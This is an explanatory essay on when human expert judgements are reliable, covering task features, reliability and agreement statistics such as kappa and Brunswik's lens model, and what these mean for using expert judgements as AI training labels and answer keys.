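# When Human Experts Are Reliable, and What That Means for Using Their Judgements as Training Data

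## What is a reliable expert?

An expert is a person with unusual knowledge or skill in some field, usually gained through training and long practice. People turn to experts for judgements they cannot make themselves, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1940s and found that their quality varies greatly between kinds of work. AI developers train and test models on expert judgements, and so pass on both the strengths and the flaws of those judgements.

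Two research traditions reached very different views of experts. Researchers in the tradition now called naturalistic decision making mostly found people who quickly saw what novices missed. This tradition grew out of the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on chess masters, and Gary Klein continued it with firefighters. Researchers in the other tradition, heuristics and biases, mostly found confident professionals who predicted badly. That tradition goes back to Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas, and Daniel Kahneman became its best-known figure. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed on most points, including that some professional intuition is excellent, some is poor, and much depends on the task. Part of the contrast also comes from a more basic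 difference in whom each tradition counted as an expert and what it compared experts with.

### Reputation and measured performance

"Expert" can mean someone whose colleagues regard them as an expert because of their qualifications, experience or reputation. It can also mean someone who gets measurably better results than other people.

Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on the judgement of peers, since much of the work they study produces no score. Kahneman and Klein describe a fire captain who counts as an expert because colleagues say a fire would have spread less had he been there. Researchers in Meehl's tradition compare the professional with the best formula a statistician can build from the same information, which is a much harder test. A clinician with twenty years of practice may well predict better than a trainee but worse than the formula, so the first group would call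 the clinician an expert and the second would record a shortfall.

Peer judgement can also pick out people with no special skill. Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, notes that people nominated as experts by their peers are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to their field, such as picking stocks. He reserves the term "expert performance" for superior results that a person can reproduce on representative tasks. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include the same requirement in their definition of expertise. They illustrate the need for it with an astrologer, who may reason carefully and consistently about the stars but make predictions that bear no relation to what happens. They require the results to be reproducible because a few good outcomes may be luck.

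*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found no statistically significant correlation between how highly experts were regarded and how accurately they answered factual questions. The study involved six workshops with 123 specialists in medicine, biosecurity, ecology and neighbouring fields. After brief introductions, each participant privately scored everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject. The participants then answered between five and ten such questions, discussed them, and answered again. Their scores for themselves closely matched their colleagues' scores for them (a correlation of 0.85), and more experienced people received higher scores. But the correlations between a person's standing and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion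 and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative correlation means that better-regarded people were more accurate.

This is weaker evidence against reputation than it may seem. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant, and after discussion five of the six correlations favoured the better-regarded participants. A handful of questions also measures each person's accuracy only roughly. A modest link between esteem and accuracy could therefore well exist, but it is hard to argue that it is nearly as strong as the participants believed.

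Other studies suggest that some credentials predict performance better than others. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and affiliation made no clear difference to their performance, though those who had published at least one report or paper gave somewhat better estimates of their own uncertainty. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025), health workers with a relevant formal qualification judged 85% of wound images correctly, against 73.1% for those with short work experience. Qualification and confidence in one's own diagnosis had a significant effect on accuracy, but years of work did not.

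Measured performance is the better standard for deciding whether to trust a judgement, but it requires a record of results, and in many professions nobody has kept one.

### Accuracy, consistency, agreement and calibration

"Reliable" covers several properties that people easily confuse. For example, a radiologist might read chest scans and state each patient's probability of lung cancer. The *criterion* is the fact that her judgement is meant to match, in this case whether the patient has cancer, which a tissue test might later establish. A *cue* is information available to her that may bear on the criterion, such as the size of a spot on the lung or the patient's smoking history.

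*Accuracy* is how closely a radiologist's judgements match the criterion. *Consistency* is how closely her two judgements of a scan match when she unknowingly sees it again a month later. *Agreement* is how closely her judgements match her colleagues' on the same scans. *Calibration* is how closely her stated probabilities match what happens. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the patients to whom she gives a 90% chance of cancer turn out to have it.

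Many people fail that last test. When people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. But *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well calibrated in their own work. Calibration alone is of little use, however. Suppose one patient in ten has cancer and a radiologist says "10%" for every scan. She is perfectly calibrated, but her readings are useless for deciding whom to treat.

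Measuring an expert's accuracy or calibration requires knowing the correct answer, which is often unavailable. It may arrive years later, or there may be no agreed way to determine it, as with a teacher's grade. Mellers and colleagues separate "gold standards", which include agreement with the facts, from "silver standards", such as consistency, which a researcher can apply without knowing the facts. In one study they describe, 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The same doctor's two estimates for a repeated case were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time, but differed by more than 20 points 13% of the time.

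The other silver standard is discrimination, which means giving different judgements to cases that differ. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, Weiss and Shanteau (2003) combined it with consistency in a single ratio, which is high when a judge separates different cases clearly and treats similar ones alike. They present both properties as necessary for expertise, but only as a partial definition of it. They are right to be cautious, because an astrologer who gave every birth date its own forecast, and repeated it word for word the next year, would score very well on the ratio.

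Agreement has the same weakness. Five radiologists might all learn from one teacher that a certain kind of mark is a tumour, when it is actually an old scar. Each would be consistent and they would agree on every such scan, but tissue tests would show that all five were wrong. Aristotle, who drew much of his zoology from people such as fishermen and beekeepers, met a similar problem. Ericsson recounts that Aristotle had to correct a belief that female fish conceive by swallowing the male's semen. He thought the mistake arose partly because fish mate so quickly that many fishermen never saw it happen. Asking more of these fishermen would not have helped, since they had missed the same thing.

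The radiologists' mistake is a *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction and can't be removed by averaging. Averaging does work on *random error*, which varies from one judgement to the next. An online psychometrics text from the Personality Project illustrates random error with students who toss a coin before stating their age, adding a year for heads and subtracting one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but the mean of ten answers from one student is close to the true age.

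### Why inconsistency limits accuracy

Inconsistency limits how accurate an expert's judgements can be, although consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Trafimow (2019), in *Drawing Conclusions about Reliability Without Measuring It*, calls this limit a truism that follows directly from classical measurement theory.

Write each of the radiologist's judgements as X = T + E. Here T is the average of the judgements she would give if she read the same scan a great many times with no memory of having seen it, and E is the random error on the day. E has nothing to do with T, with her error on another day, or with whether the patient has cancer. Now let her read a whole set of scans twice. The correlation between the two sets of readings, her test-retest correlation, equals the share of the variance in her judgements that comes from T:

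test-retest correlation = variance of T ÷ variance of X

The criterion, Y, can only correlate with the T part of her judgements, because E is unrelated to it. The random error still adds to the spread of X, and this dilutes the correlation by a factor equal to the square root of that share:

correlation of X with Y = (correlation of T with Y) × √(test-retest correlation)

The correlation of T with Y cannot exceed 1, so the correlation of her actual judgements with the criterion cannot exceed the square root of her test-retest correlation. If the test-retest correlation is 0.64, her judgements can correlate with the criterion at no more than 0.80, and only if her average reading of every scan is perfect. If it is 0.49, the maximum is 0.70.

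The ceiling is higher than the test-retest correlation because accuracy compares a noisy reading with a fact, while the test-retest correlation compares two noisy readings.

The calculated ceiling assumes that the tissue test is perfectly accurate and that the doctor doesn't remember the scans. If the tissue test makes random errors, the ceiling is lower. With a test-retest correlation of 0.81 for the tissue test, it drops from 0.80 to 0.80 × √0.81 = 0.72. If the doctor recognises a scan and repeats her earlier answer, she looks more consistent than she is, and the calculated ceiling is too high. An expert's accuracy can also be far below the ceiling, as with the astrologer whose word-for-word forecasts give a ceiling of 1 but an accuracy of zero.

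### Measuring agreement

The most obvious measure of agreement, the share of cases on which two people give the same answer, can be badly misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Artstein, writing about people who label text for computers, gives the example of a document of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which some 200 belong to a rare category. If two annotators mark completely different sets of 200, they still give the same answer on 98% of the text.

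Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians, A and C, each class the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
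| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They give the same answer on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, an observed agreement of 0.85. For the chance figure, suppose that each doctor kept to their usual rate of "abnormal" (30% for A, 45% for C) but scattered the verdicts at random. Both would say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the recordings and "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, which makes 0.52 in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could have been:

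kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Artstein's two annotators have a kappa of about −0.01, which describes their work more fairly than their 98% agreement rate does.

A single number does not show how the doctors disagree. In all three disagreements in the table, C calls abnormal what A calls normal, so C seems to have a lower threshold for alarm. The table does not show whose threshold is better for the babies. Judging that would require a criterion, such as the babies' condition at birth. The same formula can also measure one doctor's consistency if that doctor classes the recordings twice.

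Kappa in this form suits two raters and named categories. For numerical ratings, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters or random error. One version ignores a constant gap between raters, and another counts it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that a higher value on the first version than on the second indicates systematic error. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works for any number of raters, for categories or numbers, and with ratings missing. In the paper's simplest example, two observers agree on six of ten items, and alpha is only 0.095.

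### Where expert judgements enter AI

Developers of AI systems use expert judgements in several ways. The most familiar is as *labels*, the answers attached to examples. Radiologists, for instance, mark thousands of scans as "cancer" or "no cancer", and a model learns to reproduce their marks. With language models, people often rate answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a *reward model* on these judgements to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Experts also write the answer keys for tests that developers and outsiders use to compare finished systems.

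In each case the expert's judgement stands in for the criterion. If the radiologists who supply the labels all mistake an old scar for a tumour, the model learns to make the same mistake, and if those radiologists also wrote the answer key, the mistake is scored as correct.

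## Which features of a task favour expert skill?

The two research traditions also studied different professions, and Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed their disagreement to this difference. Decision researchers had mostly tested people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had mostly tested people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists, and had formed a much higher opinion of experts. Shanteau thought both accounts were correct but incomplete.

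In his own account, the Theory of Expert Competence, skilled judgement depends on five components:

1. sufficient knowledge of the field
2. the psychological traits associated with experts
3. the cognitive skills needed for tough decisions
4. the ability to use appropriate decision strategies
5. a task with suitable characteristics

Shanteau thought that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task itself, which is separate from an expert's knowledge, traits, skills and strategies. If he is right, a clinician can be knowledgeable, calm and methodical and still predict badly, because no one can predict well in that kind of work.

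### Ten contrasts between tasks

Shanteau contrasted tasks on ten features. In the table, a "stimulus" is whatever the expert has to judge. The examples of live share trading, law, psychiatry and life insurance come from *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995), which gives a similar list of obstacles to becoming an expert.

| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance | An example of each |
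|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | A soil sample; share prices during live trading |
| Judgements about things | Judgements about behaviour | The quality of a load of grain; whether a job applicant will work hard |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli | The position on a chessboard; what a patient's silence in an interview means |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | The date of an eclipse; the price of a share next year |
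| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | A weather forecast; a court verdict |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Judging cattle at a show; a legal case with no close precedent |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | A forecast of rain for tomorrow; a life insurance decision, where claims come years later |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | Soil type, which a laboratory can test; progress in psychiatric treatment |
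| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | A set of accounts, which an auditor can check item by item; an overall impression of a candidate |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Pricing insurance from tables of past claims; a therapist's interview |

The row about errors is less obvious than most of the others. One plausible reason is that people can study their mistakes when some are expected, but learn to protect themselves when they must never be wrong. Defensive medicine fits this explanation, since doctors trying to avoid lawsuits are likely to overdiagnose and then overtreat. Bolger suggests that such habits can leave experts more biased than non-experts.

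Kahneman and Klein report that Shanteau found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

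Some of these professions fit the table badly. Test pilots did well, though little about a test flight is static. Insurance analysts also did well, though it can take a long time to find out whether an insurance decision was right. The table therefore describes tendencies, and a profession can do well even when several features of its work are unfavourable.

### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein reduce the list to two conditions. One is *predictability*, which they call the validity of the environment and which means how well the best use of the available cues could predict the criterion. The other is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler point out that the conditions are linked, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. A trader can see within hours whether a share has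 gone up, but if the rise had nothing to do with the trader's reasons for buying, the trader learns a false lesson from it.

Both conditions follow from an account of intuition by Herbert Simon, one of the psychologists who studied chess masters. He argued that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to say how it differs from a cat. This works only if the situation contains a cue that goes with the right answer and the person has met the two together often enough to remember them. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them.

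Klein and two colleagues found something similar when they studied how firefighting commanders make decisions under time pressure. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of situation they faced, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If the action seemed to work, they gave the order. If they saw a flaw, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't easily fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. A quick intuition brings an option to mind, and the commander then checks it more slowly and deliberately.

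Like much work in Klein's tradition, this is better evidence of how experts decide than of how well they decide. Neonatal nurses' judgements about infection are easier to assess because they can be checked against blood tests. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses in an intensive care unit could detect babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. The researchers asked them in detail about particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned the cues into a training programme for new staff.

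This is good evidence that people can learn real cues without being able to name them. It is weaker evidence that the nurses' judgements were accurate overall, because Kahneman and Klein do not report how often the nurses suspected an infection and were wrong.

Either condition can fail on its own. Publicly available information is unlikely to predict how a share will do, because the price would already reflect any information that did, so more practice won't help. Firefighters mostly work in a predictable environment, but few have fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel. Useful cues may well exist in such a fire, but most crews have had no chance to learn them. Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments like this wicked.

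A task can be predictable even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but makes better bets on average, and practice can improve those bets.

Kahneman and Klein also make the stronger claim that people with enough talent will eventually become skilled if they have valid cues and good feedback. One of their own examples makes this doubtful. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn to judge players, yet they often overlooked important variables and gave too much weight to a player's appearance. Perhaps the scouts' feedback was worse than it seems, but it is safer to treat valid cues and good feedback as necessary for skill, not sufficient.

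The conditions also help explain which rows of Shanteau's table matter most. Static stimuli and inanimate objects seem to favour skill mainly because they tend to be more predictable. People can also be skilled at judging things that change, or other people, when there are patterns they can learn. A burning building changes by the minute, but in ways an experienced commander can anticipate, and almost anyone can hear tiredness in a familiar voice on the telephone. Repetition, feedback and objective analysis favour skill because they help people learn.

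### Why confidence is a poor guide

An answer usually comes to mind whether or not a person has the relevant skill. Suppose someone has to guess the average grade of Julie, who is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at the age of four. Most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as reading at four. They answer an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and convert the answer into a grade. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average for all students.

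A guess of this kind can feel just like the nurse's suspicion about a sick baby, and Kahneman and Klein argue that people can't tell the two apart by how they feel. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. An interviewer who hears the same flattering story from an applicant and the applicant's best friend will probably become more confident, though the second telling adds very little evidence.

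As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and interviews. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure of them. He later called this the illusion of validity.

He also could not have used his confidence to work out which condition had failed, since an assessor could feel equally sure in either case. It may be that nothing a candidate does in a field test bears much on how that person will lead soldiers, and then no amount of practice would have helped. If there were useful cues that the assessors had never learned, better training might have helped. Deciding whether to trust the judgement requires looking at the task and at the assessor's history of learning it.

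In Klein's experience, some experts do recognise the limits of their skill. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and some physicians are good at noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that experts are good at detecting when something in the outside world breaks a pattern, but find it much harder to observe the source of their own hunches. If they are right, an experienced doctor deserves more trust when saying that a case is unfamiliar than when expressing confidence in a judgement.

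### Skill in one task and not in the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both of Shanteau's lists because each profession involves different kinds of task. An auditor who is good with "hard" data, such as the money that customers owe a firm, may do much worse with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for real skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they believe it is the rule.

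Skill at one task can also make experts overconfident about related tasks. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will sell its products. But to judge whether the firm's shares are underpriced, the analyst would have to know something that the price does not already reflect. Both questions draw on the same knowledge of the firm, so neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill ends. Feedback can add to this overconfidence. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which may rightly make them confident about those, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous.

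Whether court judges are experts therefore depends on the task. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, argue that researchers should assess judges on the specific tasks they perform, not on general characteristics supposed to mark experts in every field. A judge ruling on whether a document is admissible can compare it with many earlier rulings, but a judge setting bail has to predict what a stranger will do.

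The same point applies when AI researchers decide whose judgement to rely on. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites both Shanteau and Kahneman and Klein in arguing that experts are needed to evaluate AI. It lists intelligence analysis and legal reasoning among the fields where important tasks may meet the conditions, whereas Shanteau listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. The two positions are compatible because the 2026 paper's claim is about some tasks in each field, but evidence is still needed to show which ones. For example, an analyst who identifies a vehicle in an aerial photograph may soon learn whether the answer was right, but the outcome of a ten-year forecast about whether a government will fall may only be known after the analyst has retired.

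### Objections to the list

A profession's place on the list depends on how researchers tested it, and many of the tests were poor. Bolger notes that studies of experts often used very small samples, picked people for their status, or set tasks unlike the experts' real work. One review he describes covered 25 studies of auditors and accountants, which found many of the biases that psychologists find in students, such as overconfidence and neglect of how common something is to begin with. But experience and more familiar tasks reduced many of these biases. Some of the contrast between the lists may therefore exist because researchers tested some experts, such as chess masters, on their usual work and others, such as accountants, on artificial puzzles about probability.

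Soil judges pose a different problem for Shanteau's theory. He lists them among the experts who perform well, and they can easily check their judgements against laboratory tests. Yet a study he co-wrote found that they considered irrelevant materials when classifying samples. Bolger suggests that these materials matter in other analyses soil judges often do, so they may have been ruling out other possibilities or looking out of habit. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody seems to have predicted it, and a theory that can explain every exception afterwards is hard to test.

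#### Causes or results?

Some features in the table look more like results of expertise than causes of it. People usually have to understand a task before they can build a good decision aid for it. The training programme for neonatal nurses existed only because some nurses had already learned to spot infections. Experts may also agree on what they are looking at because people in their field have already worked out what matters. If so, decision aids and agreement are signs of a mature field, and introducing them in an immature one might achieve little.

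Astrology again shows that a task can have all four of these features without supporting expert skill. Astrologers can agree on where the planets were at someone's birth, consult printed tables, do much the same task for each client and interpret a chart part by part, but the cues they use predict nothing.

But a feature can be both a result and a cause of expert skill. The nurses' training programme came from the skill of experienced staff, and it can help new staff acquire that skill sooner. Whole fields can move from the right-hand column of the table to the left in this way. Early steelmakers had no good way to measure the heat of a furnace or the carbon in the metal, and many of their failures must have looked like bad luck. Better instruments gave later steelmakers new cues, which made the work more predictable and easier to teach. A profession can often improve its feedback, methods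 of analysis and decision aids, though it has less control over whether it judges grain or people.

#### Easy and hard tasks

The two columns are meant to separate tasks that people can learn from tasks that they can't. Another complaint is that the columns could be labelled "easy" and "hard", but many learnable tasks are very hard. Chess is extremely hard, and by one estimate takes 10,000 hours to master, yet people who put in the hours do get much better. Picking shares takes no training, and training does little to improve it.

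The complaint also conflates experts' accuracy with their advantage over novices. Both groups do well on easy tasks and badly on unpredictable ones, so experts should have the largest advantage somewhere in between. As an example of an easy task, Bolger describes a study in which rated chess players were no faster than unrated ones at noticing that a king was in check, probably because the positions had few pieces and even the weaker players already had the skill.

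Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, made the closely related prediction that the gap between experts and novices would be widest on problems with a moderate amount of structure, and narrowest on problems with very much or very little. In their experiment, which used a complex and moderately ill-structured problem, experts chose fewer but more useful pieces of information than novices and evaluated non-numerical information more consistently. Their judgements were more accurate and agreed more closely, and they were more confident. When the researchers gave the problem more structure, the benefits of expertise shrank. This is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking of tasks from easy to hard, which might lead one to expect experts to stand out most on the easiest tasks.

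#### Did the cases shape the theory?

The most serious objection is to how Shanteau chose his features. According to Kahneman and Klein, he reviewed the evidence on the professions and then searched for features that separated the good performers from the bad. The features' fit with those professions is therefore not a test of his theory. With only 18 professions across the two lists and many possible features, some will separate the lists by luck. The features also tend to occur together. People who judge behaviour often face less predictable problems, get worse feedback and have no objective test to check their judgements against. We can't tell from the lists which of these makes their judgements worse.

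Later writers have kept using the approach. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018), for example, also uses task characteristics to explain why experts in different fields differ in skill. The approach's popularity doesn't answer the objection, but Simon's account offers a better reply because it gives a reason, independent of Shanteau's lists, to expect predictability and feedback to matter. People can't learn to recognise a cue that isn't there, or one whose meaning they never discover. The rows about decision aids and expected errors have no such support, so they deserve less weight. Experiments such as Spence and Brucks's also help, because the researchers change the task themselves and don't have to compare a physicist with a psychiatrist. Predictions about professions that Shanteau had not looked at would help too.

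Explaining experts' failure by a task's unpredictability can also be circular. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein take this consistent failure as a sign that the task is impossible. But if experts' failure is the only evidence that a task is unpredictable, its unpredictability can't explain why they fail. The experts might have missed cues that someone else could have used.

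Kahneman and Klein have other grounds for their view. They argue that share prices already reflect public information. For politics, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This makes it plausible that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead, but gives little reason to think the same of forecasts for next year. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to estimate how well the available cues could predict the criterion without using the experts' own success or failure.

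## How does a task's predictability limit expert accuracy?

The lens model lets researchers measure a task's predictability without relying on how well the experts perform. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it to study perception, using an analogy from his colleague Fritz Heider. People can't observe tomorrow's weather or another person's intelligence directly, so they have to infer it from cues. The cues stand between them and what they are judging (the criterion), as a lens stands between an eye and an object.

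Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgement in 1955, in a study that Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' results on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

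That figure alone doesn't show whether the psychologists were good at the task. If the best formula based on the same four inkblot scores had reached only 0.5, they would have used nearly all the useful information in the scores, but if it had reached 0.9, they would have missed a great deal.

### Two formulas from the same cues

A researcher using the lens model fits two linear regressions. Linear regression finds the weights for a set of cues that bring their weighted sum as close as possible to some quantity. In Hammond's example, one regression predicts the patients' IQ scores from the inkblot scores:

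IQ score = weighted sum of inkblot scores + error

The other predicts one psychologist's estimates from the same inkblot scores, usually with different weights:

psychologist's estimate = another weighted sum of inkblot scores + error

An equation that Tucker published in 1964 connects the two:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is accuracy, the correlation between the psychologist's estimates and the IQ scores.
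- R_e is the predictability of the task (the "e" stands for "environment"). It is the correlation between the IQ scores and the values that the IQ formula predicts.
- R_s (the "s" stands for "subject") is the correlation between the psychologist's estimates and the values that the formula for those estimates predicts. It is high when the psychologist applies much the same weights to every patient.
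- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the psychologist weights the cues much as the IQ formula does.
- C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is above zero when the psychologist picks up something about IQ that the IQ formula misses. This might be a cue that the researcher left out, or a combination of cues that a weighted sum can't express.

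The equation follows from algebra alone. We can rescale the IQ scores and the estimates so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Each is the sum of a prediction and an error, so their correlation has four parts: prediction with prediction, error with error, and each prediction with the other formula's error. The last two are zero, because the errors in a linear regression are uncorrelated with the cues. The predictions have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and a correlation of G, which gives the first term. The errors have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and a correlation of C, which gives the second.

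Researchers often call R_s "consistency", but it doesn't measure whether an expert gives the same judgement when a case is repeated. A psychologist who always gave the same patient the same estimate would still have an R_s below 1 if those estimates also depended on something unrecorded, such as the patient's handwriting. R_e is a similarly imperfect measure of predictability, because it covers only what a weighted sum of the recorded cues can predict.

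### The same skill on two tasks

Suppose two experts each have a G of 0.8 and an R_s of 0.8, and that C is zero, so the second term disappears. If the first expert's task has an R_e of 0.9, their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.58. If the second expert's task has an R_e of 0.3, their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.19. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the first expert was competent and the second close to useless, though both used their cues equally well.

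Predictability also limits how much training can improve accuracy. If the expert learned to weight the cues perfectly and applied those weights consistently, G and R_s would both be 1 and accuracy would equal R_e, a gain of 0.32 on the predictable task but only 0.11 on the unpredictable one. If only R_s rose to 1, accuracy would equal that of a model of the judge, which applies the expert's own weights without random error.

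An expert can beat R_e when C is above zero. Suppose the expert on the unpredictable task notices something useful that the researcher didn't record, so C is 0.5. The second term is then 0.5 × √(1 − 0.3²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.29, and total accuracy rises from 0.19 to 0.48, well above the R_e of 0.3. A low R_e therefore caps an expert's accuracy only if the researcher has recorded the cues that matter and used them well.

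### Why people are bad at spotting lies

Across 206 studies, people distinguished lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else. One explanation is that people look for the wrong signs. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars concerned their gaze, but avoiding eye contact is not a valid sign of lying. Another is that liars give few signs of any kind.

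Hartwig and Bond's *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) used the lens model to decide between these explanations. It pooled results from experiments in which people, typically students, lied or told the truth and others judged them. The judgements were less closely related to eye contact than people's stated beliefs would suggest. The judges tended to suspect speakers who gave few details, and liars do give somewhat fewer.

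In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) pooled lens model results for 249 tasks from 86 papers. The table shows the averages that Hartwig and Bond quote from that work beside their own figures for lie detection.

| | Lie detection | Average of 249 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r_a) | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well a formula reproduces the judgements (R_s) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
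| Matching (G) | 0.93 | 0.80 |

People seem to weight the signs of lying about as well as they could. Weighting them perfectly would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23, or to 0.36 if R_s were also 1. Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend finding ways to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, which would raise R_e, rather than teaching people which signs to look for.

They calculated the matching figure rather than measuring it directly, dividing 0.21 by 0.36 × 0.63, which assumes that C is zero. If C has the small positive values found in other fields, G falls to between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still close to the average for other tasks. The estimates of R_e also varied a lot between experiments, with the middle half ranging from 0.24 to 0.65. Weak cues convincingly explain poor performance in the typical experiment, but a detective who can check a suspect's story against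 phone records has a more predictable task.

### Do people use cues better in predictable tasks?

Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no sign that G and R_s are higher where R_e is higher, as we would expect if people need a predictable environment to learn which cues matter. In their 2007 working paper with the same title, which covers a slightly different set of 259 tasks from 78 papers, R_e has a correlation of only 0.08 with R_s and about zero with G. R_e correlates with accuracy (0.40), but less strongly than R_s (0.52) or G (0.77) does.

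This casts some doubt on Kahneman and Klein's claim that people need a predictable environment to become skilled at all. It doesn't change the point that predictability limits accuracy, which follows from the equation.

Most of these tasks were a poor test of that claim. About four in five took place in a laboratory, and a similar share used novices. The researchers usually supplied the cues, so participants didn't have to discover what to look for, which was the hard part for the neonatal nurses who learned to spot infections. Most tasks had only two or three cues, and with so few, giving each the same weight often comes close to the best formula. The median G was already 0.91, so greater predictability could raise it only a little. Few of the tasks were very unpredictable. R_e averaged 0.79, so the results are weak evidence about work such as picking shares, where R_e may be close to zero.

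Among tasks with more than three cues, the average G was 0.80 when people had to infer the cues and 0.67 when researchers supplied them. If supplied cues made matching easy, we would expect the opposite. The comparison may not be fair, since people who infer cues may be working on more familiar problems, as a forecaster reading a weather map is, but supplied cues still can't be the whole explanation for how well people match.

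The field studies are a better test because they are closer to ordinary work, and their results differ. Across 45 field tasks, R_e had a correlation of 0.52 with R_s and 0.22 with G. The correlation with G was not statistically significant, but with so few tasks, the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.5. People whose work is more predictable may therefore apply their rules more consistently, but there is little evidence that they have better rules.

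Even the 0.52 has another possible explanation. Researchers who know a field well will probably record the cues that matter in it, and those cues will help predict both the outcomes and the experts' judgements. R_e and R_s would then rise together even if predictability did not help the experts.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results are evidence against a general rule that people use cues badly when outcomes are noisy. They neither support nor refute the narrower claim that professionals can't discover useful cues in an unpredictable environment, because so few participants had to discover any.

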